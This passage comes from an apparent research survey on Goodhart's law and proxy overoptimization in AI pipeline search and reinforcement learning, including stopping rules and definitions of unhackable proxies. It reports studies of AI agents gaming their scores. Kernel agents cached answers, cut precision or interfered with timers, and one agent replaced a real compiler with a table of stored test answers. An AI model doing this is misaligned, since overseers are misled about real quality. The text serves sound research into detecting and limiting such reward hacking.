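The smooth decline is an average over many searches. In any single search, true quality rises slowly until the first exploit appears, then drops at once to −2 as the winning proxy score jumps to 8.

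The example also shows a weakness of theorems about limits. With a billion draws, several ordinary candidates would probably score above 8, and the winner would have a true quality of more than 4. This proxy is benign according to the limiting results, but no practical search would make that many draws, and between roughly 60 draws and tens of millions, the owners would do better picking at random.

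Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would do worse than best-of-n on the same candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes how such training multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and how a weaker penalty can amplify errors in the score. In this example, the formula gives a peak true quality of only 0.10, at a λ of about 4, and true quality falls to −0.25 at a λ of 2. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but this weighting also depends on their size, so a score of 8 lowers true quality well before exploits become common. Distance from the starting system also gives little warning, because a system that chooses an exploit every time is only 4.6 nats away.

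### Two worlds with the same scores

The jump to 8 could also come from real breakthroughs, so it isn't a reliable signal to stop. Suppose that in a second world, the 1% of candidates that score 8 have a true quality of 4, and everything else is the same. Expected true quality is then 0.98 at 5 draws, 1.37 at 10, 2.11 at 30 and 3.19 at 100, with no decline.

The proxy scores have the same distribution in both worlds after any number of draws, so a stopping rule that uses only those scores must behave the same way in both. If it halts at 11 draws, it gets the best result in the first world but misses more than half of the available 3.19 in the second. If it continues to 100, it does well in the second world but ends below the starting point in the first. More proxy scores or better statistics would not help, because the scores contain no information about how they relate to true quality.

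This is the identification problem, and it affects any method that relies on the proxy scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, uses the shape of the upper tail of the scores to analyse when strong selection is risky. Tail shape may be a useful guide when it correlates with error, but it can't distinguish the two worlds, because their tails are identical.

Measuring true quality reduces the problem but does not remove it. Gui and colleagues show that even knowing the true quality of every candidate in a finite pool cannot guarantee that a rising quality curve will keep rising when the search draws more candidates than the pool contains. A fault in the top 0.1% of candidates can change the average result of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the full quality range, but that of best-of-1,000 by up to 63%. Ten rounds that looked safe may therefore be very weak evidence about the thousandth.

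Every stopping rule thus has to bring in information from outside the scores. It may take one of four forms.

If a known bound e limits the proxy's error in either direction, then a candidate that scores more than 2e above the current one must be better. In the first world, the proxy's error on an exploit is 10, so a valid bound would require a rise of more than 20 points, which the search would never find. Using a tighter bound would in effect assume that there are no exploits. In reinforcement learning, a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can serve the same purpose.

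A proxy trained on few human comparisons can support less search than one trained on many. Counting the comparisons requires no new measurements, but using the count to set a search budget means assuming that the search will produce candidates similar to the ones people compared.

**Structure in the outputs.** Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses no correctness labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the group with the higher average contains the right answers, and applies their formula for when the wrong answers catch up. That assumption is the outside information the rule relies on. It would fail badly in the first world, where the higher-average group consists of exploits. Even given the exact distributions, the formula would put the crossover at about 9 million draws, but the actual peak is at 11 draws.

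One accurate measurement of the true quality of a candidate that scored 8 would distinguish the two worlds. Rating randomly chosen candidates would be much less efficient, since it takes 299 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top group.

### Proxies that leave nothing to exploit

Owners could avoid the problem with a proxy that never ranked two options in the wrong order, though ties would be acceptable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward.

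They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen, worth 3.

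Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst, but a third policy is 50% of the way from worst to best by the proxy and only 30% by the true reward. A mixture that runs the best policy 40% of the time and the worst policy 60% of the time is at 40% on both measures, so moving from the mixture to the third policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. The same construction works whenever the two measures place a policy at different points between worst and best.

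For any finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy provably exists. This applies to a pipeline search that tries 60 fixed harnesses, so some simplified score would be safe for it. But the pipeline's owners cannot tell whether their own score is safe without knowing how the 60 harnesses rank by true quality, and if they knew that, they would not need a proxy.

The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a pipeline's owners care about, which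 is whether the search leaves them worse off than when they started. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, since a search can pass its peak and lose most of its gains without falling below the starting point.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, developers must limit the set of possible policies, limit the optimization, or stop optimizing rewards.

### The case for a limit

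Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a similar conclusion about training general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, but with a different argument. They argue that any training objective is a proxy because developers cannot express everything they want in a formula. Whether strong optimization of that proxy helps or harms depends on the tail of its error. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know that tail or locate beforehand the point where optimization becomes harmful. Developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting what the model can represent.

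The identification problem supports the central claim if the proxy score is the only evidence. But a goal may be measurable even if nobody can write it down. People can often judge whether an answer is good without a formula, and enough of their judgements would reveal part of the error distribution. The tail is hard to measure mainly because extreme cases are rare and a search may create new kinds of candidate as it runs. This makes predicting the turning point unreliable, but not necessarily impossible.

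Maier and colleagues also consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default, because an error that can grow in many directions is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. The evidence for this is mixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example shows that tail thickness alone does not determine whether over-optimization is harmful. Gui and colleagues found few downturns in real sets of answers, but those sets were small and came from models that were not adapting to the score.

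Not knowing where the breaking point is doesn't by itself make stopping early the best choice. In the world with breakthroughs, an early stop loses most of the gain. A limit makes sense when going too far does more harm than stopping too soon. Maier and colleagues think it does, because they expect continued optimization of increasingly autonomous systems to end in an irreversible loss of human control. The owners of a customer-service pipeline may be able to recover by restoring last week's version, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

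Setting a safety margin also requires an estimate of where true quality peaks. In the exploit example, the peak comes at about 70 draws when 0.1% of candidates are exploits, at 11 when 1% are, and at 2 when 10% are. A cap of 20 draws would be needlessly low at the 0.1% rate and far too high at the 10% rate, so choosing a cap means estimating how common exploits are.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal argument for limiting an agent's capabilities, and it has the same gap. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. For any smaller amount of information, some proxy still improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem guarantees that such a limit exists but does not show how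 to find it.

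## What happens to true quality during pipeline search

Gao and colleagues scored answers with a gold reward model at many stages of each run to draw their curve. Drawing the same curve for a pipeline would require true scores for many successive candidates from one search, which researchers have rarely collected. More often, they score the first and last pipelines on held-out tasks or report how much the proxy score exceeds the true score.

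True quality can rise even as the gap between it and the proxy score widens. Suppose a search raises a pipeline's proxy score from 60 to 80 and its true quality from 60 to 65. The gap is now 15 points, but the pipeline has improved. If true quality had instead risen to 70 and then slipped to 65, the gap would be the same, but the search should have stopped earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the true and measured error of the candidate that currently leads the search. Overtuning is the difference between that candidate's true error and the lowest true error of any earlier leader. Only overtuning shows that true quality has fallen from an earlier peak, and measuring it requires true scores for the earlier leaders.

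The choice of true score also limits what a study can find. A study that applies the same metric to new data, as with Hu and Tang's held-out tasks, cannot detect overoptimization. Detecting it requires a true score that measures something the proxy leaves out, such as whether a faster component makes the whole system faster.

### Gains that shrink but last

In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026) searched over complete programs that prepare a table of data, fit one or more learning algorithms to it and predict a category for each row. A language model wrote four programs from a short description of the task. It then produced eight generations of 12 variations, and the search kept the best four programs after each generation. The search scored each program by its accuracy on part of the training data held out from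 fitting. The researchers used the official test data only after the search ended, to score each run's winner and first program.

In 611 runs with a working first program, the median gain from the first program to the winner was 3.21 points on the search's own score and 2.95 points on the test data. The winner beat the first program on test data in 586 runs, tied with it in 6 and did worse in 19. The first program is a low baseline, though, since the model wrote it without any feedback. On the search's own score, the winner's median lead over the best of the four initial programs was only 1.58 points. And because the comparison covers only the first program and the winner, some runs may have peaked on test data halfway through and then lost part of their gain. By candidate 50 of 100, the median run had already made 91% of its eventual gain on the search's own score.

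Gains shrink much more when the score is noisy and the validation set is small. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to tune the two prompts of a pipeline that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Language model judges decided whether each cited page was relevant and supported the claim, and a wrong answer set the whole score to zero. The search had 24 tasks to learn from and 24 for validation. The researchers kept 500 more for a final test, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

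The validation score rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 test tasks, the gain was 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two more runs gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the test tasks. All three searches produced a real improvement, but its size was hard to judge from the validation score. The run with the smallest validation gain had a larger test gain than the run that gained 0.202 on validation.

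Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but Lumer and colleagues found that this list did not explain the inflated score. On those 24 training questions, the new prompt gained only 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics. The validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so the list could hardly have helped there either. They attribute the inflated score to picking a winner on 24 tasks with a noisy judge, which is the selection noise that Hu and Tang measured.

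The same judges scored the test tasks, so a prompt tuned only to their preferences would have gained there too. As a check, a model from another company rescored 12 of the tasks and found a gain of 0.129 for the new prompt, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. The sample is tiny, but it shows no sign that the gain was limited to the original judges. The score also does not include running costs. In a trial of six questions, the new prompt used about 32% more tokens per question, which some owners would count as a loss of quality.

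### Gains that vanish

True quality has fallen during hyperparameter optimization, an older kind of automated search that tunes a learning algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed runs from seven published collections, in which a program tried settings at random or from a fixed grid and chose the one with the lowest validation error. This is close to best-of-n, and the main source of error is noise in the validation score.

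Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest true improvement the search reached. If the true error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 17%, the search has lost 2 of the 5 points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means the final settings are worse than the default or the first ones tried.

About 60% of runs lost nothing, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best improvement. About 10% lost more than they had gained and ended worse than they began. Overtuning varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

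The 10% is a share of only those runs in which true performance improved at some point by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues left out the rest, about 38.5% of all runs, because dividing by a tiny improvement gives meaningless values. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the 10% could be too low. Noise pushes the figure up, because the true errors are estimated on a test set and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, which makes the later loss look larger than it was. Even so, these runs are the broadest evidence that an outer search can pass a turning point. The cause is ordinary overfitting, so more validation data should reduce the loss.

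Lumer and colleagues may have seen true quality fall in prompt search as well. When they replaced the written feedback that GEPA normally uses with a single number, the average validation gain over two runs was 0.040, and the average change on 120 held-out tasks was −0.021. One run found no improvement to accept, so the other must have gained about 0.08 on validation and lost about 0.04 on held-out tasks. If scores varied between tasks as much as in the main experiment, the standard error of that loss is about 0.03, so the loss could easily be chance. But the experiment does show that the transferable gain of 0.075 that ordinary GEPA achieved on the same tasks disappeared.

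A gain can also depend on one exact setting. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of tasks to stand in for a long benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their program swapped tasks in and out until the pattern of agents' results on the subset resembled that on the full benchmark. They then used the subset to estimate the full score of an agent whose results had not been used in the selection. With 50 tasks, the estimate was off by 2.16 points on average, compared with 4.02 for random subsets that covered all levels of difficulty. With 49 tasks it was off by 4.36 points, and with 51 by 4.21. One task more or less should make little difference, so much of the advantage at 50 is probably luck. At 32 tasks, the method beat random selection by only about half a point.

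*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of this problem. The KV cache is the memory in which a language model stores its intermediate results for the text it has read, and the search evolved rules for discarding part of it. Over four versions, with changes by the researchers in between, the score rose from 76.9 to 85.5 in a test that discarded 12% of the cache. When the researchers discarded 25%, the latest rule fell about 20 points behind existing methods, and at 83% it fell about 40 points behind. This shows that the gain did not extend to other settings, but without a comparison to earlier versions of the rule, it doesn't show whether the search had made the rule worse there. The researchers then moved the search to the 83% setting and gave it different signals.

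### A gap that widens with more steps

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by a team at Weco AI, recorded how the gap between proxy score and true quality changes during a search. The team later reprinted it as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The main experiment concerned GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The search loop worked as in pipeline search, except that it changed only one program. Each run lasted 100 steps. The proxy score was the kernel's speed on its own. To measure true quality, the researchers used the kernel in training a complete model and checked whether training ran faster.

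They ran three models on 43 kernel tasks, three times each, and counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster. Across all versions of the agent, 73.8% of results were reward hacking. They also set ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, where the proxy used a few test cases and the true score used a larger hidden set. On these problems, the reward hacking rate was 46.8%.

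On the kernel tasks, the proxy success rate exceeded the true success rate by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. The researchers suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

These figures do not show that true quality fell. If proxy successes had risen from 50% to 85% of tasks while true successes rose from 23.6% to 27.2%, the gap would have widened by the reported amount, and the later steps would still have done some good. The study's definition of reward hacking is also broad. It covers cheating, such as making a kernel run faster by disabling calculations needed for training, but it can also cover honest improvements. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise can easily hide. The study would count that as reward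 hacking if the measured training speed failed to rise. Both cases give an owner who pays for each step a reason to stop, though only cheating does damage.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through self-critique. From time to time, the agent reviewed the history of its own search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If so, the warning went into its later prompts. On the kernel tasks, the results depended heavily on when these reviews took place:

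| When the agent reviewed its search | Reward hacking, kernels | Reward hacking, scheduling and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Nothing in the method explains why reviews after 15% of steps would help when reviews after 10% or 20% do not, so part of that improvement may be chance. Reviewing every new best score makes more sense, since that is when an exploit would appear. Those reviews gave the best result on kernels and the worst on the other problems. The second column is unreliable because there are only ten of those other problems, but it does not support self-critique as a general remedy.

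In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested search on larger programs, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent could see tests of single features, such as whether a database can join two tables, but hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. Three kinds of search loop, including Karpathy's autoresearch, brought the visible score close to its maximum, but the typical gap between visible and hidden scores never closed. In the later steps, the gap grew under two of the loops and stayed roughly level under autoresearch.

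Part of this gap would exist without optimization pressure, because combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time. An unfinished program would do worse on the hidden tests even if the agent hadn't gamed the visible ones. Adding combined tests to the visible set shrank the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, because the agent now had a reason to fix what it had neglected. On a compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points.

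Scores on familiar tests can also improve while an area of quality goes unmeasured. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, guided by a standard collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so more work on it would never have exposed this fault.

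One result goes against the trend. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's harness and selects the rewrites by a numerical grade. The paper also tests successive agents on kernel tasks, which played no part in the selection, and counts exploits using a design like Weco AI's. Across 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setup, later agents hacked the reward less often than earlier ones. The experiment could not determine which rewrites were responsible. One possible reason is greater skill, since Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, though none had a gap of zero. The result shows that selection on a score need not make a system more inclined to cheat, but because the tasks were of a new kind, the experiment did not test whether the agents had learned to exploit the grade that selected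 them.

### Sudden jumps

The clearest fall in true quality comes from a single search in *SpecBench*, where the task was to write a C compiler. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. True quality collapsed in this one replacement, with no gradual decline that a monitor could have detected.

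Such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench* but seem more common where speed is the score. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that measured speedups in early runs sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The kernel computed its answer once and returned a stored copy on later calls, which still passed the correctness checks. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, automatic checks and a language model reviewer rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit calculated with less precision than the task required. Others interfered with the timer or hid work from it.

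If each candidate independently had a 14.5% chance of being an exploit, ten candidates would include at least one 79% of the time. In the earlier example, where every exploit outscored every ordinary candidate, true quality peaked at two draws when 10% of candidates were exploits. Real searches will differ, because exploits probably cluster on certain tasks and some gain very little. Still, if a search for fast kernels accepted the measured speed without further checks, true quality could start to fall almost at once.

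Poudel and colleagues also found a sudden exploit in their KV-cache search. One edit broke a requirement that the evaluator did not check, and the candidate received an artificially high score. They added the missing check, so the evaluator now rejects such candidates as invalid, and continued the search. Stopping would have given up any later gains, but this kind of repair only works for exploits that somebody notices.

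### How far the smooth curve carries over

None of these studies shows the smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. Their curve was an average over many questions, but a pipeline search returns one pipeline, whose true quality changes only the handful of times that a new candidate takes the lead. In the runs by Kitharidis and colleagues, the typical winner was four edits away from one of the initial programs. In the main run by Lumer and colleagues, the winning prompt was three edits away from the original. True scores from four or five pipelines could reveal a large drop, but they are too few to fit a two-coefficient curve and predict where it will turn.

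An average over many searches might still decline smoothly, as in the earlier example with one exploit in a hundred. The widening gap on the kernel tasks is such an average. A company that runs thousands of similar searches could use this kind of curve to set a common budget, but the owner of one pipeline could use it only to estimate how likely the search is to have gone wrong by a given step.

Pipeline search also differs from best-of-n because each proposal builds on earlier ones. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) ran 12 search loops on five tasks. Candidates generally grew more alike as a search went on, and the quality of the early ones helped predict how good the best would eventually be. Once an exploit takes the lead, later candidates tend to copy it, whereas independent draws would keep producing candidates without the exploit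 at the same rate. The number of draws at which best-of-n peaks may therefore be a poor guide to when to stop a pipeline search.

The result also depends on how true quality is measured. Kitharidis and colleagues found that gains lasted, but they measured only the same kind of accuracy on new data. The large gaps on kernels and in *SpecBench* appeared when researchers checked something that the proxy left out. A customer-service pipeline scored by a judge model is closer to these cases, because the judge scores only the conversation, while the owner also cares whether the customer's problem stays solved. For such a pipeline, a gain that holds on held-out conversations rules out little more than luck and overfitting.

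## A stopping rule from the geometry of reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule for reinforcement learning in small, fully specified environments and proves that it halts before true quality falls. The rule uses the proxy reward, the distance the policy has moved, and an upper bound on how far the proxy and the true reward can disagree. That bound is the outside information that any stopping rule needs. Most of its assumptions fail in pipeline search, but the geometry behind the rule explains how true quality can start to fall even when the proxy is simple and free of noise.

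### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy's return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

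The occupancy measure describes how often a policy takes each action in each state. It is a list with one number for every pair of a state s and an action a:

η(s, a) = sum over all steps t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. If we write η and the reward R as vectors, the return is their dot product, η · R. The return is therefore a linear function of occupancy, even when the policy is complicated.

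The occupancies that policies can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat walls and corners like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. A policy is on a wall when it never takes some action in some state, because an action's frequency can't go below zero. A policy at a corner always takes the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions.

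A reward function gives the direction in this space in which return rises fastest. Only the part of the reward vector that lies along the polytope affects how policies compare, since the rest adds the same amount to every policy's return. Karwowski and colleagues project the proxy and the true reward onto the polytope's dimensions and measure the angle between the projections. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's projected direction also raises the true reward.

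### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A hypothetical help-desk assistant receives billing and technical questions in equal numbers and gives each a short or a long answer. With two states and two actions, the polytope is two-dimensional, and here it is a square. Let x be the share of billing questions that get a long answer and y the share of technical questions that do. The proxy reward is 2x + y, because the scorer favours long answers to both. The true reward is 2x − y, because long answers help customers who ask billing questions but confuse those who ask technical ones. The angle between the two rewards is 53°.

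Training starts in the middle of the square, with answer lengths chosen at random. It moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, two units across for every unit up.

| Position | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right-hand wall | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both rewards rise until the path meets the right-hand wall, where every billing question already gets a long answer. The only way to raise the proxy further is to go straight up the wall, giving long answers to more technical questions, which lowers the true reward. Longer technical answers were doing harm from the start, but the gain on billing questions outweighed this harm until the path reached the wall.

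In a larger polytope, the path meets many walls and changes direction at each one. The true reward may start to fall at any of these turns, or at none of them. If the true reward in the example were x + 2y, it would keep rising all the way to the corner.

The rate at which the proxy rises never increases along such a path. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy most per unit of distance. If one stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the route taken. That line lies inside the polytope, so steepest ascent would have followed it instead. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this kind of path.

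### The rule

Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the projected proxy reward. The proxy then rises, per unit of distance, by cos φ times the length of the projected proxy reward. The true reward could point up to θ away from the proxy on the opposite side, which puts it at an angle of φ + θ to the step. If that sum exceeds 90°, the step lowers at least one true reward that the bound allows. This happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the rule is to stop before the first step for which

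(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy reward)

The length on the right is the steepest rate at which the proxy can possibly rise, so the rule halts training when the rate drops below a fixed share of that maximum. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary state it correctly.)

| Upper bound θ | Cosine of θ | Stop below this share of the steepest rate | Largest turn allowed |
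|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 17% | 80° |
| 30° | 0.87 | 50% | 60° |
| 60° | 0.50 | 87% | 30° |

If a proxy is at 60° from the true reward, which many people would call moderately good, training has to stop once the proxy's rise slows even slightly. In the help-desk example, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and by 1 along it, which is 45% of the steepest rate. With θ at its correct value of 53°, the threshold is 80%, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest on this path. The true reward is 2 in the bottom right corner, but following the proxy would never lead there.

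Up to the stopping point, every step has raised every true reward within the bound, and the next step would lower at least one of them. Karwowski and colleagues also state that this point has the highest worst-case true reward on the path, but this is not always true, because after the path has turned, a step can lower one possible true reward while raising whichever was lowest.

Training may stop too soon, because the step that harms one possible true reward usually helps most of the others. A bound of 53° also allows a true reward of x + 2y, which is only 37° from the proxy. If that were the true reward, stopping at the wall would give up a third of the available gain, and the proxy scores would be the same as before.

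Karwowski and colleagues offer a bound on this loss for proxy and true reward vectors of length 1:

best possible true return − true return at the stop ≤ diameter of the polytope − (distance from start to stop) × cos θ

The diameter is the greatest distance between any two points in the polytope, and it limits how much true return the policy could have gained. The last term subtracts what the policy has already gained, counted at the worst-case rate. In the help-desk square, the bound is 1.41 − 0.56 × 0.6 = 1.08, while the actual loss is 0.34. The argument for the bound also treats all movement as movement along the proxy's direction, which is accurate only up to the first wall.

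### What the tests found

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on thousands of small artificial tasks. Some were grids that an agent had to cross, including some with a cliff it could slip from. Others were trees of choices or environments of up to 512 randomly connected states. For each task, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They increased the optimization pressure by making the policies less and less random.

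The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments. This figure includes falls of any size, and small ones were the most common. The rewards were randomly generated, so the figure is little evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. When the proxy was more distant from the true reward, the true reward fell further and tended to peak earlier.

The researchers had created the true rewards, so they could work out the correct angle for the rule. With a valid angle, it prevented the fall in every case, but it often gave up a lot of true reward. These are the losses under one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results:

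| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

In the four-fifths of experiments where the true reward never fell, stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference. It often lost reward in the remaining fifth too. For runs with a fall, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line that estimates the average loss from stopping as 39% minus 1.86 times the size of the fall prevented. By that estimate, stopping increases reward on average only if the fall would have exceeded about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation, but it supports their advice to use the method where avoiding a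 fall is essential. An owner who wants the highest average quality would often do better without the method.

### When the angle is wrong

Setting the bound too high makes the rule stop training sooner than necessary but keeps the guarantee, while setting it too low can remove the protection altogether. In the help-desk example, any θ below about 27° puts the threshold under 45%, so training continues up the wall and loses as much true reward as it would without the rule. A bound of 40° is also too low but happens to stop training in the right place.

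Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain the bound. If a proxy was learned from data, the amount of data and the learning method may indicate its accuracy. An expensive true evaluation, such as expert judgement, could also be used to estimate the bound directly.

They also sketch a version that tightens the bound during training. It starts at 90°, where the rule permits no movement, and gets a better proxy and a smaller angle from an oracle. Training then runs until the rule would stop it, and the oracle supplies another improvement. If the angles shrink towards zero, the procedure provably reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests to the oracle. Using the early stop as a signal to gather more information avoids most of the losses in the table. But the proof assumes the oracle's bounds are always valid, and the researchers did not test the procedure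 on a real source of feedback.

### Does it stop too early to be useful?

Readers raised this objection under the forum post announcing the paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One commenter imagined an agent that plays Mario and earns a point for every unit it moves to the right. Early in training, Mario would go right more often than with random button-pressing, so he would also be more likely to fall into the first pit. If the true reward were for falling into pits, it would rise at first, then drop when Mario learned to jump. The commenter argued that to protect every such reward, training would have to stop before the first obstacle.

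Another reader replied that this was partly right in spirit, but that a bound on the angle rules out goals that conflict with the proxy as much as falling into pits does. The commenter also seemed to be picturing small changes to the policy, whereas the rule tracks changes in occupancy, which take some account of where actions lead. The reader called how to obtain such a bound "a pretty big question" and did not yet think highly of any existing ideas.

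The tests show that the rule has some use, since the typical loss in randomly connected environments was close to zero. But even with the correct angle, losses were largest in the grid with a cliff, the test environment most like Mario's pits. A cautious owner who set the angle somewhat above the correct value would stop even sooner.

John Wentworth, another commenter, objected to the angle itself. If a proxy is within ε of the true goal everywhere, maximizing the proxy gives a result within 2ε of the best possible. In his view, the familiar failures happen because a proxy that works in ordinary conditions stops working entirely in new ones. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which tracked the real aim well until people started farming snakes to collect it.

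One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the difference comes from how the paper measures distance. The angle gives every state and action equal weight, including those that people rarely encounter. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on everyday behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The author concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that can estimate the distance as they go, but conceded that many of the necessary numbers are hard to approximate.

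This answer preserves the theorem but makes θ much harder to set. An official who compared the bounty with the real aim before anyone farmed snakes would have found near-perfect agreement and set θ to a small angle. The rule would then have allowed the farming.

### What a pipeline search lacks

Karwowski and colleagues could not compute steepest ascent exactly even in their test environments, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so they approximated it with ordinary training methods. For a pipeline of language models, the occupancy measure itself is too large to compute. A reply of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, and each would need its own entry.

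Even if somebody could compute the distance, it would mean little. Two pipelines that never produce the same wording are equally far apart in occupancy whether they differ in their greetings or their answers. A harmless rewording could therefore count as a large movement with no proxy gain, which would halt the search. The rule's threshold also requires the steepest possible rate of proxy gain, which comes from a complete table of rewards, but a pipeline's owner has proxy scores only for the outputs the search has produced.

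Under steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance steadily shrinks, so after one slow step all later ones will be slow too. In pipeline search, which proceeds by separate edits, a useless edit can come just before a very good one. The guarantee still holds, because the theorem compares any two policies, whether or not they are close together or in sequence. An owner could therefore use the inequality to accept or reject single edits and continue the search after a rejection. This would avoid some unnecessary stops but would still require the distance and the angle.

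The rule could also miss a failure like the one in the *SpecBench* compiler search, where the agent replaced a working compiler with a table of stored answers. The rule treats slow proxy gains as the warning sign, but this change raised the proxy score very quickly. With a correct angle, the rule would have rejected the change, because the visible and hidden tests disagree completely about such a table. But an owner who had estimated the angle from genuine compilers would have set it too small, and the large gain in score would have looked safe.

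### Replacing the angle with a correlation

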